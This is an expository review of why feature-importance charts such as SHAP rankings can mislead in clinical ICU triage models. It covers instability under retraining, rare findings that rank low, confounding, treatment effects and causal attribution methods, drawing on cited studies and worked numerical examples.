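- In *Cross-Model Explainability Consistency in Hepatitis C Stage Classification*, the two methods shared between one and four of their top five features, depending on the model and the stage of disease.
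- In *Heart failure risk prediction based on machine learning and interpretability analysis*, both methods picked the same top three, namely the heart's pumping function, diabetes and age.
- In *Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction*, the highest rank correlation between any two of SHAP, LIME and permutation importance was 0.11, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship.

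The diabetes paper points out that the three methods measure different things, so there was little reason to expect their results to match. But agreement between methods doesn't show that the model is right. The heart failure paper calls the three features its two methods agreed on "indisputably the core predictors", but both methods were describing the same model. If that model had learned something false, both results could have reflected the same error.

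### Retraining and small samples

Most training procedures involve some randomness, for example in which patients or variables each tree uses. When two variables are near-duplicates, the model may therefore rely on one of them after one training run and on the other after the next.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that no ranking method can always be faithful to the model, stable when someone retrains the model, and complete, meaning that it orders every pair of features. Suppose one model relies more on blood test A and an equally good model relies more on blood test B. A faithful ranking must place A above B for the first model and B above A for the second, so it is not stable. A ranking that always places A above B is unfaithful to the second model. Calling the two tests a tie makes the ranking incomplete.

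Caraker and colleagues checked the proof by computer and found unstable rankings in 68% of the 77 public datasets they surveyed. They propose averaging the SHAP values from at least 25 retrained models and reporting ties where the order is not clear. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) summarises another approach, which is to report the range of a variable's importance across all models that perform well enough.

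The problem is worst when variables are close to interchangeable. In the Boston data, systolic and diastolic pressure had a correlation of 0.5, and every other pair of continuous variables was below 0.25. Retraining might therefore swap the two pressures and leave the rest of the ranking mostly unchanged. In other datasets, blood pressure can move much further up or down the ranking. *Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2026) trained many models on resampled patients from Framingham, a long-running US heart study. The two blood pressures ranked first and second in one model and at the bottom in some others.

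How stable a ranking appears across models depends on which part of it researchers compare. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026), a paper on goods transport, compared rankings of 47 features across six types of model. The full rankings were highly correlated (0.83 to 0.98) because all the models gave most features very little importance. A clinician is unlikely to read past the top five features, but two models' top fives typically had only about three features in common, and one pair shared just one.

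Small cohorts add sampling error because a few unusual patients can change the averages. Researchers can estimate this error with bootstrapping, which draws new samples from the original patients, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the ranking each time. The stability of rankings differs between studies of similar size. In *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery*, Algeffari, Alhasson and Alharbi (2026) studied 233 patients after weight-loss surgery, and the top five features held in 70% of 200 resamples. They warn that their ranking may reflect sampling variation. *Machine learning prediction of oxygen therapy in pediatric Mycoplasma pneumoniae pneumonia* used a training set of only 165 children, but each of the top five features stayed in the top five in at least 98 of 100 resamples.

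A small study can produce a stable ranking if a few variables are much stronger than the rest. Researchers can test stability by resampling the patients, but if they keep the same trained model, they miss the variation that comes from retraining. Resampling patients from one hospital also can't show what the ranking would be at another.

### Why rare but serious findings rank low

Even a perfectly stable ranking may be a bad guide to an individual patient, because averaging across patients gives common features more weight than rare ones.

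Take a yes/no finding that adds *β* to the log-odds in a simple additive model and is present in a share *p* of patients. SHAP compares each patient with the average, so a patient with the finding gets a contribution of *β*(1 − *p*), and a patient without it gets −*βp*. Averaging the sizes of these contributions gives

$$\text{global importance} = p \cdot \beta(1-p) + (1-p)\cdot \beta p = 2p(1-p)\beta$$

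If 1% of patients have a finding that adds 2.0 to the log-odds, its global score is 2 × 0.01 × 0.99 × 2.0, or about 0.04. A common variable that shifts every patient's log-odds by 0.2, up or down, ranks higher because its score is 0.2, about five times as large. Yet for a patient who starts at a 5% risk, the common variable raises the risk to about 6% at most, while the rare finding raises it to about 28%.

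The complaint of low blood pressure in Liu and colleagues' data is a real case of this kind, with 448 ICU admissions among 1,575 patients. Being male, by contrast, made only a small difference:

| | Complaint of low blood pressure | Male sex |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all patients | 0.8% | 49% |
| ICU rate with the feature | 28% | 6.0% |
| ICU rate without it | 5.1% | 4.7% |
| Difference in log-odds | 2.0 | 0.26 |
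| Global importance from the formula | 0.03 | 0.13 |

On these figures, sex would score about four times as high as a complaint of low blood pressure. No sensible triage nurse would prioritize them in that order. The calculation uses raw rates and treats each feature on its own. A fitted model would attribute some of the complaint's importance to the measured blood pressure, which would probably lower the complaint's score further.

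The same formula helps explain why rankings change when developers group diagnosis codes. Hospitals record diagnoses with thousands of detailed codes, most of them rare. Suppose ten codes each apply to a different 1% of patients, and each adds 2.0 to the log-odds. Entered separately, each scores 0.04. Combined into one variable that covers 10% of patients, they score 0.36. Grouping may move the diagnosis from the bottom of the chart to the top, even though the patients and their risks are the same.

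Vatiwutipong, Keeratisiwakul and colleagues (2026) show in *xMICD*, using real ICU records, that the way diagnoses are coded can change which features rank as important. They predicted death in the ICU from eICU diagnosis codes, which they represented in several ways. With the raw codes, the top features included respiratory failure, cardiac arrest and acute kidney failure. With standard disease groups, the top features were broader categories such as respiratory disorders and infections. When they instead scored how closely each patient's diagnoses resembled a set of reference codes, "do not resuscitate" became an influential feature, which it had not been with the raw codes. Predictive accuracy was similar with the raw codes and the resemblance scores.

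Vatiwutipong and colleagues explain that a patient can score high on the "do not resuscitate" feature without having such an order, because the patient's other diagnoses resemble those of people who are dying. A clinician who took the label literally could easily make a serious mistake about the patient's wishes.

### What a ranking leaves out

Suppose two patients need the last ICU bed. The model's global ranking is the same for both, so it gives no reason to choose one over the other. A clinician needs their actual readings to compare them. Knowing that lactate is the top feature doesn't help if a patient's lactate is normal or nobody has measured it.

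Even with the readings, a ranking doesn't show at what level a value becomes worrying. Stenwig and colleagues had to plot each feature's contribution against its value to find this out. In three of their models, the white blood cell count began to raise the predicted risk of death between 10,000 and 15,000 cells per microlitre. In the naive Bayes model, this happened between 15,000 and 20,000. These thresholds come from the models and are not medical cut-offs.

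A ranking also includes only what the developers put into the model. Consciousness ranked first in three of the four eICU models, but it could not appear in the ranking from the Boston database, which had no record of it at triage. Liu and colleagues also left out some rare complaints, including vomiting blood, although 133 of the 575 patients (23%) who came in with it went to the ICU. They excluded patients with extreme readings too, such as a systolic pressure below 60, so some of the sickest patients had no influence on the ranking. They acknowledge that those readings might have carried important information.

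Most bar charts also omit uncertainty. They show a single number for each feature, but not how much that number would change in another sample or model, or how much the predicted risk itself depends on the choice of algorithm.

Perhaps the most important omission is how much the patient would gain from intensive care:

$$\text{benefit} = \text{risk of death on the ward} - \text{risk of death in the ICU}$$

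One patient might have a 90% risk of death on the ward and 88% in the ICU, while another has a 40% risk on the ward and 15% in the ICU. A mortality model would rank the first patient higher, but ICU admission would reduce that patient's risk by 2 percentage points, compared with 25 for the second. The variables that best predict death may therefore not be the ones that best predict benefit from ICU admission.

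The patient's wishes and the number of free beds can also determine whether the patient is admitted. Adding bed numbers to the model would not help much, because a high ranking for bed occupancy would show that occupancy had affected past admissions, which a doctor with one bed left already knows.

### Better uses for a global ranking

Global rankings are more useful to the people who build and check models, because their questions are about the model itself.

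One use of a global ranking is finding leaked inputs, which are variables that give away the outcome because they date from the same time or later. Algeffari and colleagues' main model classified whether patients' diabetes was in remission. Its inputs included current blood sugar, which is part of the definition of remission, and others from the same follow-up, such as weight regained since surgery. When the researchers removed the inputs closely tied to the outcome, the AUC fell from 0.889 to 0.760, though the size of the fall is uncertain because the test set had only 23 patients.

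The eICU diagnosis codes are similarly suspect because Vatiwutipong and colleagues took them from the same ICU stay in which they predicted death. A cardiac arrest code may record the event that killed the patient, which nobody would have known about at triage. If cardiac arrest appears near the top of a ranking, the developers should check when staff entered the code.

A ranking can also help a hospital decide what to test before it uses a model. If temperature ranks high, the next step is to plot how the predicted risk changes with temperature, which is how Stenwig and colleagues found that three of their models treated fever as protective. Another check is to alter inputs that should not matter. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) did this with models that predict acute kidney injury, changing the time of day and the mix of laboratory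 tests in hospital records. Hundreds of decisions flipped, and the patients affected were largely different between two models that differed only in their random seed. A high rank for time of day would be a good reason to run such a test, but the test would still be needed if the rank were low.

Rankings can also help developers choose variables for a simpler score. In *Explainable AI to Guide the Design of Interpretable Prediction Models From High-Dimensional Data*, Yan and Tsaftaris (2026) used a complex model's SHAP values to recommend which of 409 features a standard statistical model of falls could drop, using data from 220,341 Scottish patients. Following the recommendations, they removed 304 features and added a few nonlinear terms and interactions. The simpler model had 129 parameters, compared with 423 for the standard model with every feature. It ranked patients slightly better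 (0.722 against 0.713 on a measure similar to the AUC) and was better calibrated. An ICU score would need the same kind of test on patients held back from training.

Finally, a hospital can recalculate the ranking every few months to look for drift, meaning changes in the patients, the equipment or the way staff record data. If oxygen saturation drops from second place to tenth, a new monitor may be sending its readings to the wrong field. *Ordinal Clinical Outcome Modeling with Temporal Validation to Support Hospital Capacity Planning* does a related check, testing whether SHAP importance stays stable across resampled data and over time. Recalculating the ranking would not catch every kind of drift. If all patients became sicker in a way the inputs didn't capture, the predicted risks would be too low while the ranking stayed the same, so hospitals would still need to compare predictions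 with outcomes.

### Does a plausible ranking validate the model?

Many papers argue that a model is trustworthy because its top features make medical sense. Yilmaz Başer, Evran and Cifci (2025), in *Machine Learning-Augmented Triage for Sepsis*, make this argument for a model that predicts death among patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The top three features in one passage are:

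- the ratio of C-reactive protein, which rises with inflammation, to albumin, a blood protein that tends to fall in severe illness;
- qSOFA, a quick bedside score for suspected sepsis;
- the ratio of procalcitonin, a marker of bacterial infection, to the white blood cell count.

Yilmaz Başer and colleagues write that this ranking matches established sepsis markers and so reinforces the "clinical validity" of what the model learned.

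A sensible list of top features does rule out some failures. If the top feature had been the patient's record number, for example, the model would clearly have been broken. But how much a sensible list should raise our confidence in the model depends on how often flawed models also produce one.

Suppose, for illustration, that there are 100 sound models and 100 flawed ones, and that 95 of the sound models and 85 of the flawed ones have plausible rankings. A plausible ranking then raises the chance that a model is sound from 50% to only 53%, while an implausible ranking lowers it to 25%. Whenever most flawed models have plausible rankings, clinicians learn little from a plausible ranking and much more from an implausible one.

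Flawed models probably often produce rankings that look medically sensible, because developers usually choose inputs that doctors already consider important. Yilmaz Başer and colleagues built their ratios from "domain knowledge and prior evidence" that linked them to organ failure and death in sepsis. Almost any order of such inputs would have looked reasonable. The paper gives two different orders and presents both as medically sensible. Another passage ranks the ratio of neutrophils to lymphocytes (two types of white blood cell) third.

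Leaked inputs are especially easy to mistake for valid ones, because a variable that is part of the outcome is bound to look relevant. Algeffari and colleagues correctly describe their top features, including weight regain and blood sugar, as consistent with "well-known metabolic principles". But they also warn that several of these features rank high partly because they were measured together with the outcome.

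Doctors could also find different rankings convincing. *Standalone LLM and a Pre-specified Agentic Pipeline for Explaining ICU Mortality Predictions* (2026) used a small sample of eICU data and ranked age, lowest oxygen saturation, blood urea nitrogen (a marker of kidney function), lactate and respiratory rate highest. The paper says these match well-established predictors of ICU death. The coma score, which came first in three of Stenwig and colleagues' models, is not in the top five, perhaps because the inputs differed.

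Stenwig and colleagues' results are the clearest evidence against the argument. Their random forest had a sensible ranking, with the coma score first, yet it doubled the predicted risk of death for some patients and treated high fever as protective. Naive Bayes had the lowest AUC of the four models, but its use of temperature was the closest to medical theory.

The sepsis model's ranking also doesn't show how often the model is wrong. At the chosen cut-off, the model missed 56 of the 300 patients who died, nearly one in five. It also wrongly predicted death for 42 survivors, and Yilmaz Başer and colleagues treat the strong feature contributions in those cases as further support for the model's reasoning. If explanations count in the model's favour even when its predictions are wrong, it is hard to see how they could test its reasoning.

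The paper also describes its data inconsistently. It gives the main cohort as 1,000 patients, selected from 3,000, but says elsewhere that the researchers tuned the models on 45,000 patient encounters. Every patient in the main cohort had already been admitted to the ICU, so the data cannot show which emergency patients need a bed there. The proposed dashboard nevertheless includes the suggestion "Prioritize ICU transfer".

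The paper offers better evidence than the ranking. Yilmaz Başer and colleagues tested the model, without retraining it, on ICU patients from a Boston database and report an AUC of 0.94. Because the model could have done badly on this test, the result is some evidence of how well it orders new patients by risk. It does not show whether using the model improves triage decisions.

Some clinical researchers now state the limits of these charts. *Association of the systemic immune-inflammation index with consciousness disturbance* studied 213 patients with blood clots in the veins of the brain. A note under its SHAP charts says that SHAP and LIME describe how the fitted model behaves and do not establish "causality, biological mechanism, or clinical validity".

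## Does an important variable cause the outcome, or show what to treat?

When a variable has the longest bar on an importance chart, it is easy to read three different claims into that bar:

- the variable moved the model's score;
- the variable caused the illness or made it worse;
- changing the variable would help the patient.

The chart is evidence only for the claim about the score. Anyone with access to the model can check that claim by changing the input and running the model again. The claims about cause and treatment are about patients, and checking them requires knowing how similar patients fare with and without the change. A model fitted to past records rarely contains that information.

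Cause and treatment are also separate questions. Old age makes most acute illnesses more dangerous, but doctors cannot reverse it. Ventilators keep people alive even though the lack of a ventilator did not cause their illness.

### From "caused the score" to "treat this"

*Explainable artificial intelligence model to predict acute critical illness* (Lauritsen, Kristensen et al., 2020) describes xAI-EWS, an early-warning system built from 163,050 hospital admissions in Denmark. It uses 27 laboratory tests and six vital signs to predict sepsis, acute kidney injury and acute lung injury in hospital patients generally, a task close to ICU triage but not the same. For each prediction, the software works backwards through the neural network and gives every reading a share of the score, called its relevance. For one patient with a predicted sepsis risk of 76.2%, the readings with the most relevance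 were a high breathing rate, a high pulse and low albumin.

Lauritsen and colleagues argue that clinicians need such explanations because they intervene once they understand "which clinical parameters have caused the high EWS" (early-warning score). The parameters do literally cause the score, because the computer calculates it from them. But the passage moves straight from what raised the score to a "targeted clinical intervention", and a reader could easily conclude that the intervention should target those parameters.

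For the sepsis patient, that would mean slowing the breathing and pulse and infusing albumin while leaving the infection untreated. Albumin tends to fall in severe illness, so a low level can be a strong sign of sepsis without having caused it. A clinical trial would be needed to show whether an albumin infusion helps. Lauritsen and colleagues don't claim otherwise, and their discussion describes only correlations that the model has learned.

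A clinician glancing at the same chart might also make the smaller mistake of thinking that the patient was getting worse, because the dots for pulse and breathing rate grew as the time of the prediction approached. The pulse and breathing rate themselves did not seem to rise. The dots grew because the model gives more weight to recent readings.

### Confounding

A variable can predict an outcome because a third factor influences both. Van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2024), in *The risks of risk assessment*, give an example from PREDICT, a model of five-year cardiovascular risk based on the records of over 400,000 people in New Zealand. For a woman who smokes, takes blood pressure tablets and has a systolic pressure of 120, the estimated risk is 11%. If the user changes only the tablet input, to "no tablets", the estimate falls to 8%.

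An importance chart for this model would show the tablets raising the woman's predicted risk, and anyone who read this as treatment advice would stop them. Van Geloven and colleagues think confounding is the most likely explanation. Doctors prescribe these tablets to people with a history of high blood pressure, which itself raises cardiovascular risk but is not included in the model.

Fitting the model only to people who take no tablets would still give about 8%, because their doctors had seen less reason to prescribe. The same problem arises in the ICU with vasopressors, drugs that raise dangerously low blood pressure. Doctors give them to patients in shock, so "on a vasopressor" can predict death even if the drug is saving lives.

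The other variables in a model can also change what a bar means. In a model fitted to the records of more than 17 million UK adults, current smokers had a lower risk of dying from covid-19 than non-smokers with the same values for the other variables. The researchers warned against interpreting this as causal, but according to van Geloven and colleagues, the result almost led France to exclude smokers from its policies for shielding vulnerable people.

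They suggest two reasons for the odd result. The model also included lung diseases, which smoking can cause, so comparing smokers and non-smokers with the same lung disease hides the harm smoking does by damaging the lungs. And a non-smoker's lung disease is more likely to have another cause, perhaps a genetic one, which may also make covid-19 more dangerous.

### Treatment that has already worked

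*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a US project from the mid-1990s that trained models to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the others at home. On one dataset, a neural network reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, but the researchers decided it was too risky to try on patients. A less accurate model made of readable rules had learned from the same kind of data that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

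The pattern was real because pneumonia patients with asthma usually went straight to the ICU, where the care was so effective that they died less often than pneumonia patients in general. A hospital that used the model as planned might have sent them home without the treatment that had made them appear low-risk.

Caruana and colleagues reanalyzed data on 14,199 of the pneumonia patients, 10.9% of whom died, using a type of model whose parts a reader can inspect one graph at a time. This model, too, predicted lower risk for patients with asthma. It also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care, but say this needs further investigation.

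The ICU explanation for asthma is less certain than most retellings suggest. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the American Association for the Advancement of Science's summary of a 2017 talk to the association, the doctors on the project say that patients with asthma "probably" went to hospital at once, or possibly to the ICU. They add that people with asthma probably watch their breathing more closely and seek help sooner.

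The bar for asthma would look the same whether the low death rate came entirely from ICU care or partly from early arrival, but the implications for triage differ. If ICU care accounts for the low death rate, treating these patients at home would deprive them of the care that protects them. If early arrival accounts for some of it, that part of the advantage might remain wherever doctors treated them.

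Caruana and colleagues suggest repairing the model by deleting the asthma term or redrawing it so that asthma raises predicted risk. Someone has to notice the problem before making either repair. Deleting asthma and retraining the model might not be enough, because wheezing is also among the 46 inputs and the model could learn part of the same pattern from it.

### A worked example

Some invented numbers show how much damage this can do. Suppose doctors have always sent patients with condition A to the ICU and have kept everyone else on the ward:

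| | Would die on the ward | Would die in the ICU | Died in the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with condition A | 20% | 5% | 5% |
| Other patients | 10% | Unknown | 10% |

A model trained on these records gives patients with condition A a 5% risk and the others 10%. In log-odds, condition A contributes

$$\ln\frac{0.05}{0.95} - \ln\frac{0.10}{0.90} = -0.75$$

relative to the other patients, so a force plot would show it as a blue arrow that lowers the risk. The prediction is perfectly calibrated, and the explanation accurately describes the model. But the triage doctor needs a different number:

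$$\underbrace{P(\text{death}\mid \text{A, usual care})}_{\text{the model's prediction: }5\%} \;\neq\; \underbrace{P(\text{death}\mid \text{A, ward care})}_{\text{what the doctor needs: }20\%}$$

Now suppose the hospital starts giving ICU beds to the patients with higher predicted risk. Patients with condition A go to the ward, and their death rate rises from 5% to 20%. If there are 100 of them, 15 more die. Giving their beds to 100 typical patients from the other group could prevent at most 10 deaths, because only 10 of those patients would have died on the ward. Overall, at least 5 more patients would die.

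Monitoring would probably reveal this mistake eventually, but only after patients had died. If there were 100 patients with condition A and 900 others, and the others' outcomes did not change, the model's AUC would fall from 0.53 to 0.45, which is worse than guessing.

Other mistakes make a model look better. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) imagine a cancer centre that decides to reserve palliative radiotherapy for the patients with the longest expected survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours have shorter expected survival, so they lose the treatment, even though their tumours respond better to it. They then die sooner, as the model predicted, and the model's AUC rises. The paper proves that this can happen in a simple setting with one yes/no feature and a past policy of treating everyone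 or no one.

ICU triage carries the same danger when beds are scarce and doctors turn patients away as too sick to benefit. Suppose a hospital used to admit everyone to the ICU, where 40 of 100 patients with condition B and 90 of 900 others died. The hospital then refuses ICU beds to patients with condition B because of their high predicted risk, and 80 of the 100 die on the ward. Deaths in this group have doubled, but the model's AUC has risen from 0.62 to 0.72. If the developers now retrained the model, condition B would rank as more important, with its contribution doubling from 1.79 to 3.58 in log-odds, because the hospital had stopped treating these patients in the ICU.

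Checking calibration would show that something had changed, since the model predicted that 40% would die and 80% did, but it would not show whether the change was good. A model that leads doctors to give more effective treatment also loses its calibration, because their patients do better than predicted. Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that, in their setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it has not changed anyone's outcome.

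### Tests as a record of doctors' concern

Hospital records show what doctors were worried about as well as how ill their patients were. To measure how much this matters, Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, examined whether 272 common laboratory tests predicted three-year survival among all 669,452 patients treated at two Boston hospitals in one year. Three-year survival is very different from the outcomes that matter in ICU triage, and many of the patients were never seriously ill, but triage models use the same kinds of records.

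For 233 of the 272 tests, patients who had the test had a different chance of survival from those who didn't, whatever the result. For 211 of those tests, their chance was lower, and blood gas tests, which doctors use to check breathing and acid levels, had some of the strongest links with death. Agniel and colleagues were also able to compare results with timing (the hour, the day of the week and the gap since the previous test) for 174 tests. The timing predicted survival better than the result for 118 of them.

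The white blood cell count, which often rises with infection, shows how strong the effect can be:

| White blood cell test | Result | Alive three years later |
|---|---|---|
| At 4 am | Normal | 85.4% |
| At 4 pm | Abnormally low | 93.0% |
| At 4 pm | Abnormally high | 91.4% |
| Less than a day after the last one | Normal | 78.9% |
| At least a year after the last one | Abnormally low | 97.4% |
| At least a year after the last one | Abnormally high | 95.3% |

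Agniel and colleagues explain that doctors generally see only sick patients in the middle of the night and seldom repeat a test within a day unless they are worried. The difference between inpatients and outpatients explained some, but not all, of the effect of the hour. The hour itself does nothing to the patient's health, so moving the test to the afternoon would lower a model's estimate without helping anyone.

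A model can pick up this signal even if its developers never enter the time of a test. In the pneumonia data, a blood urea nitrogen of 0 usually meant that nobody had measured it or that staff assumed it was normal. Caruana and colleagues' model predicted a lower risk for patients with that value, probably because doctors had not thought they needed the test. Filling in missing results doesn't fully remove the signal. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* (2026) describes a model that estimates the missing values first, and notes that the model still has partial access to information about which tests doctors ordered.

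Researchers studying intensive care have mistaken this signal for biology. *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* (2024) describes a daily rhythm in critically ill patients' blood sugar that researchers first attributed to the body clock. Later work showed that at least part of the rhythm arose because staff test sicker patients more often.

Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, tested how well a model could predict outcomes from doctors' behaviour alone. They trained models on demographic and administrative data from 42.9 million admissions, with no test results or vital signs. Adding the first day's charges, which record what clinicians ordered, gave an AUC of 0.89 for death in hospital, close to that of published models that use full medical records.

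This creates a risk of double counting in triage. Suppose a doctor orders a blood gas because a patient looks unwell, and the order itself raises the patient's score. The doctor may take the higher score as a second opinion, when it partly reflects the doctor's own concern.

### Pain in the Boston triage data

A label based on past admissions can make a warning sign look reassuring. In Liu and colleagues' Boston data, the median pain score was 0 among patients who went to the ICU and 3 among the rest. Of the 15,775 patients who came in with chest pain, 424 (2.7%) went to the ICU, compared with 5.3% of all patients. Every other pain complaint in their table also had a below-average ICU rate, including abdominal pain at 4.4%, back pain at 3.3% and joint pain at 2.0%.

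A model that follows these figures predicts a lower chance of ICU admission for a patient in pain. If a nurse gave that patient morphine and entered the new pain score, the predicted chance would rise even though the patient felt better. Few clinicians would conclude that pain protects people from critical illness, but the same mistake is harder to spot with a less familiar variable.

Liu and colleagues do not explain the pattern, so any explanation is interpretation. Some of the sickest patients are unconscious or confused and cannot rate their pain, and staff may record a 0 for them. The pattern could also come from who goes to an emergency department. If people come either because they are in pain or because they are dangerously ill, those without pain are more likely to be dangerously ill, even if pain and danger are unrelated in the wider population. Van Geloven and colleagues describe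 the same effect among users of a covid-19 app. If inactive people and people with symptoms are both more likely to use the app, exercise will appear to raise the risk of infection among its users.

The chest pain result has other possible explanations. Chest pain has many harmless causes, and people with it have good reason to go to hospital quickly. At the Boston hospital, staff who recognised certain major heart attacks stopped triage and took the patient straight to a room. Liu and colleagues excluded patients with missing triage data, so some of the most dangerous cases may not be in the dataset. Other patients with heart attacks may have gone to a cardiac ward instead of the ICU, in which case the result would reflect where the hospital sends heart patients. None of these explanations would justify refusing someone an ICU bed because they have chest pain.

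Liu and colleagues suggest in their discussion that triage staff could use the predicted probabilities to judge how severe a patient's condition is. They are more cautious in their limitations, where they write that the model "did not directly determine the severity" of patients' conditions. The cautious reading is safer because the label records where patients went.

A label named after a medical condition can also record doctors' past decisions. Lauritsen and colleagues lacked the oxygen measurements needed to identify acute lung injury, so they used the need for a breathing mask or similar support instead. Their lung injury model therefore partly predicts when Danish doctors will start that treatment.

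### When the most important variable is a treatment

The confusion is most dangerous when staff control the variable. *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (Brown, Oguss and colleagues, 2026) compared types of explanation for a model that predicts whether a ward patient will die or move to the ICU within 24 hours. The model was trained on 284,302 admissions in Chicago. One of its inputs is delivered FiO₂, the percentage of oxygen in the air the patient breathes, which is 21% without extra oxygen.

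For one high-risk patient, the contribution of delivered FiO₂ at the latest time point was 4.5 standard deviations above the average contribution. The researchers also produced a counterfactual explanation, which is a set of changes to the inputs that would bring the prediction below the alarm threshold. The changes were a lower heart rate, a lower breathing rate, a higher blood pressure and less oxygen.

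The counterfactual makes sense as a description of a lower-risk patient, because healthier patients need less extra oxygen, but using it as a treatment plan could kill the patient. Nurses and doctors turn up the oxygen when the lungs are failing, so a high setting is a sign of how ill the patient is. Turning it down would lower the score at first, but it could also starve the organs of oxygen and make the heart beat faster. The counterfactual omits these effects because it leaves every other reading unchanged.

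The method has no safeguard against this. It searches for the fewest features to replace with another patient's values to get under the threshold, and it does not check whether a change is possible, safe or useful. Brown, Oguss and colleagues do not present the result as treatment advice, but a tired clinician could still read it that way, especially because some of the other changes, such as raising a low blood pressure, are real treatment goals.

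Fluid is a harder case because it might itself cause harm. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind the Boston triage models, studied patients who had had heart bypass surgery. Their paper, *Development and external validation of an interpretable machine learning model*, describes a model that uses eight features from the first 24 hours to predict which of these patients will stay in the ICU for more than three days. Deciding when a patient can leave the ICU is also part of triage. The top feature by SHAP was the amount of fluid the patient received in those 24 hours.

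In their discussion, Liu, Lu and colleagues write that too much fluid makes the heart muscle swell, delays recovery and lengthens the ICU stay. This is plausible, but their model would look the same if doctors had given more fluid to patients who were bleeding or had falling blood pressure, and these patients had stayed longer because they were sicker. Giving less fluid would help in the first case but could be fatal in the second. The meta-analysis they cite in support concerns surgery for congenital heart defects and also reports an association.

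They acknowledge in their limitations section a "reverse-causation concern" that their data cannot fully resolve. The fluid signal builds up between the 6th and 24th hours in the ICU, when staff are already responding to the patient's condition. The length of the stay can also affect the fluid total directly, since a patient who leaves after 15 hours has only 15 hours of recorded fluid. However, only 4.7% of patients stayed less than 24 hours, and the top three features were the same without them.

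The paper on SARIR, another 2026 model, is much clearer about how doctors should use it. SARIR predicts death within 28 days of starting renal replacement therapy, such as dialysis, in patients with sepsis and acute kidney injury. It reached an AUC of 0.82 at a hospital in Wuxi, China, whose data were not used in training. Kidney function, circulation and overall severity ranked highest in its SHAP analysis. The paper says that the score can help doctors group patients by risk and discuss the outlook with families, but should not guide whether or when to start renal replacement.

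That limit arises because every patient in the data had received the treatment, so there was no evidence of what would have happened without it. Developers often ignore this problem. Van Geloven and colleagues cite a review of 58 studies of models for patients on ECMO, a machine that puts oxygen into the blood outside the body. All 58 used only patients who had received ECMO, yet the stated main aim of 11 was to help doctors decide whether to start it. Death-risk models trained only on ICU patients likewise lack data on what happens to patients who are not admitted.

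### When prediction is enough

A variable can help predict an outcome without causing it. A blood test at 4 am is a sign of danger even though the hour itself is harmless, and a model that ignored such signs might rank patients less accurately. Agniel and colleagues say that the effects of hospital routine on patient records can be useful for understanding patients' health, as long as researchers model them explicitly.

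An example from trauma care shows how a non-causal predictor can help. *Association of Time to Definitive Hemostasis With Mortality* found that patients with injured abdominal organs were less likely to die when doctors took longer to stop the bleeding. The paper attributes this at least partly to selection, since the sickest patients don't survive a long delay. It describes the results as "predictive rather than explanatory" and suggests that they could still inform triage. A trauma team can reasonably expect a patient who arrives after a long transfer to be fairly stable, but it should not delay transfers to try to improve survival.

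Prediction is enough when the decision will not change the predicted risk. Van Geloven and colleagues give psychological support and care planning as examples. Forecasting how many beds an ICU will need tomorrow is similar, as long as the hospital keeps treating patients in the same way. Prediction may also be enough when acting on a wrong score does little harm. If an intensivist comes to the bedside sooner because of a high score and the patient turns out to be fine, the hospital loses a few minutes of the intensivist's time.

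Low scores need more careful interpretation because they may reflect the effects of treatment. QRISK3, which UK family doctors use when deciding whether to prescribe statins, estimates the ten-year risk of heart disease and stroke. Its developers ignored statins that people started during those years. Van Geloven and colleagues point out that someone may therefore appear to be at low risk because similar people later took statins. Similarly, an ICU patient may have a low score because of the care that the unit is providing, which the patient would lose if moved to a ward.

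Choosing who gets the last ICU bed does change the risk, so a prediction is enough only if the model estimates each patient's risk if they stay on the ward, and patients at higher risk also gain more from the ICU. For example, if intensive care halved everyone's risk of death, it would lower a 40% risk by 20 percentage points and a 10% risk by 5. Ranking patients by their ward risk would then put them in the right order, even if none of the model's variables caused their illness. The 5% risk for Condition A doesn't meet the first requirement, because it comes from patients in the ICU. The second isn't met when some high-risk patients are too sick to benefit. An importance chart cannot show whether either requirement is met.

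## Can causal methods make importance scores safe to act on?

Several research groups have tried to build causal knowledge into importance scores. Their methods can remove some misleading bars, but they depend on a correct account of what causes what, and several explain only the model's score. To learn who would gain from an ICU bed, researchers have to estimate the effect of admission itself, and hospital records are least informative about that effect for the sickest patients.

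### Seeing a value and setting it

A causal graph is a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects, as in bleeding → low blood pressure → high lactate. The arrows may come from medical knowledge, experiments or an algorithm that searches data for them.

The graph separates two situations in which a prediction model receives the same input. A high lactate is evidence of shock when a doctor finds it in a patient, but not when the doctor caused it with an infusion. Researchers write the second case as do(lactate = 6). On the graph, this means fixing lactate at 6 and deleting every arrow that points to it, while keeping the arrows that lead out of it.

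### Explaining the model's score

In *Asymmetric Shapley values*, Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019) average only over the orders of arrival in which known causes come before their effects, rather than over every order. In the earlier example with a 40% risk, lactate's share was 20 percentage points and blood pressure's was 15. If the user declares that low blood pressure raises lactate, only one order is left, and lactate's share becomes 30 and blood pressure's 5, even though the model and patient are the same. If the user instead declares that lactate is the cause and blood pressure the effect, the shares become 10 and 25.

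Frye and colleagues tested the method on a model that used US census data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000. They specified only that age, sex, race and native country come before the other eight features, such as education and marital status. The score for sex rose from fairly small to the largest, because sex helps to predict several of the later features.

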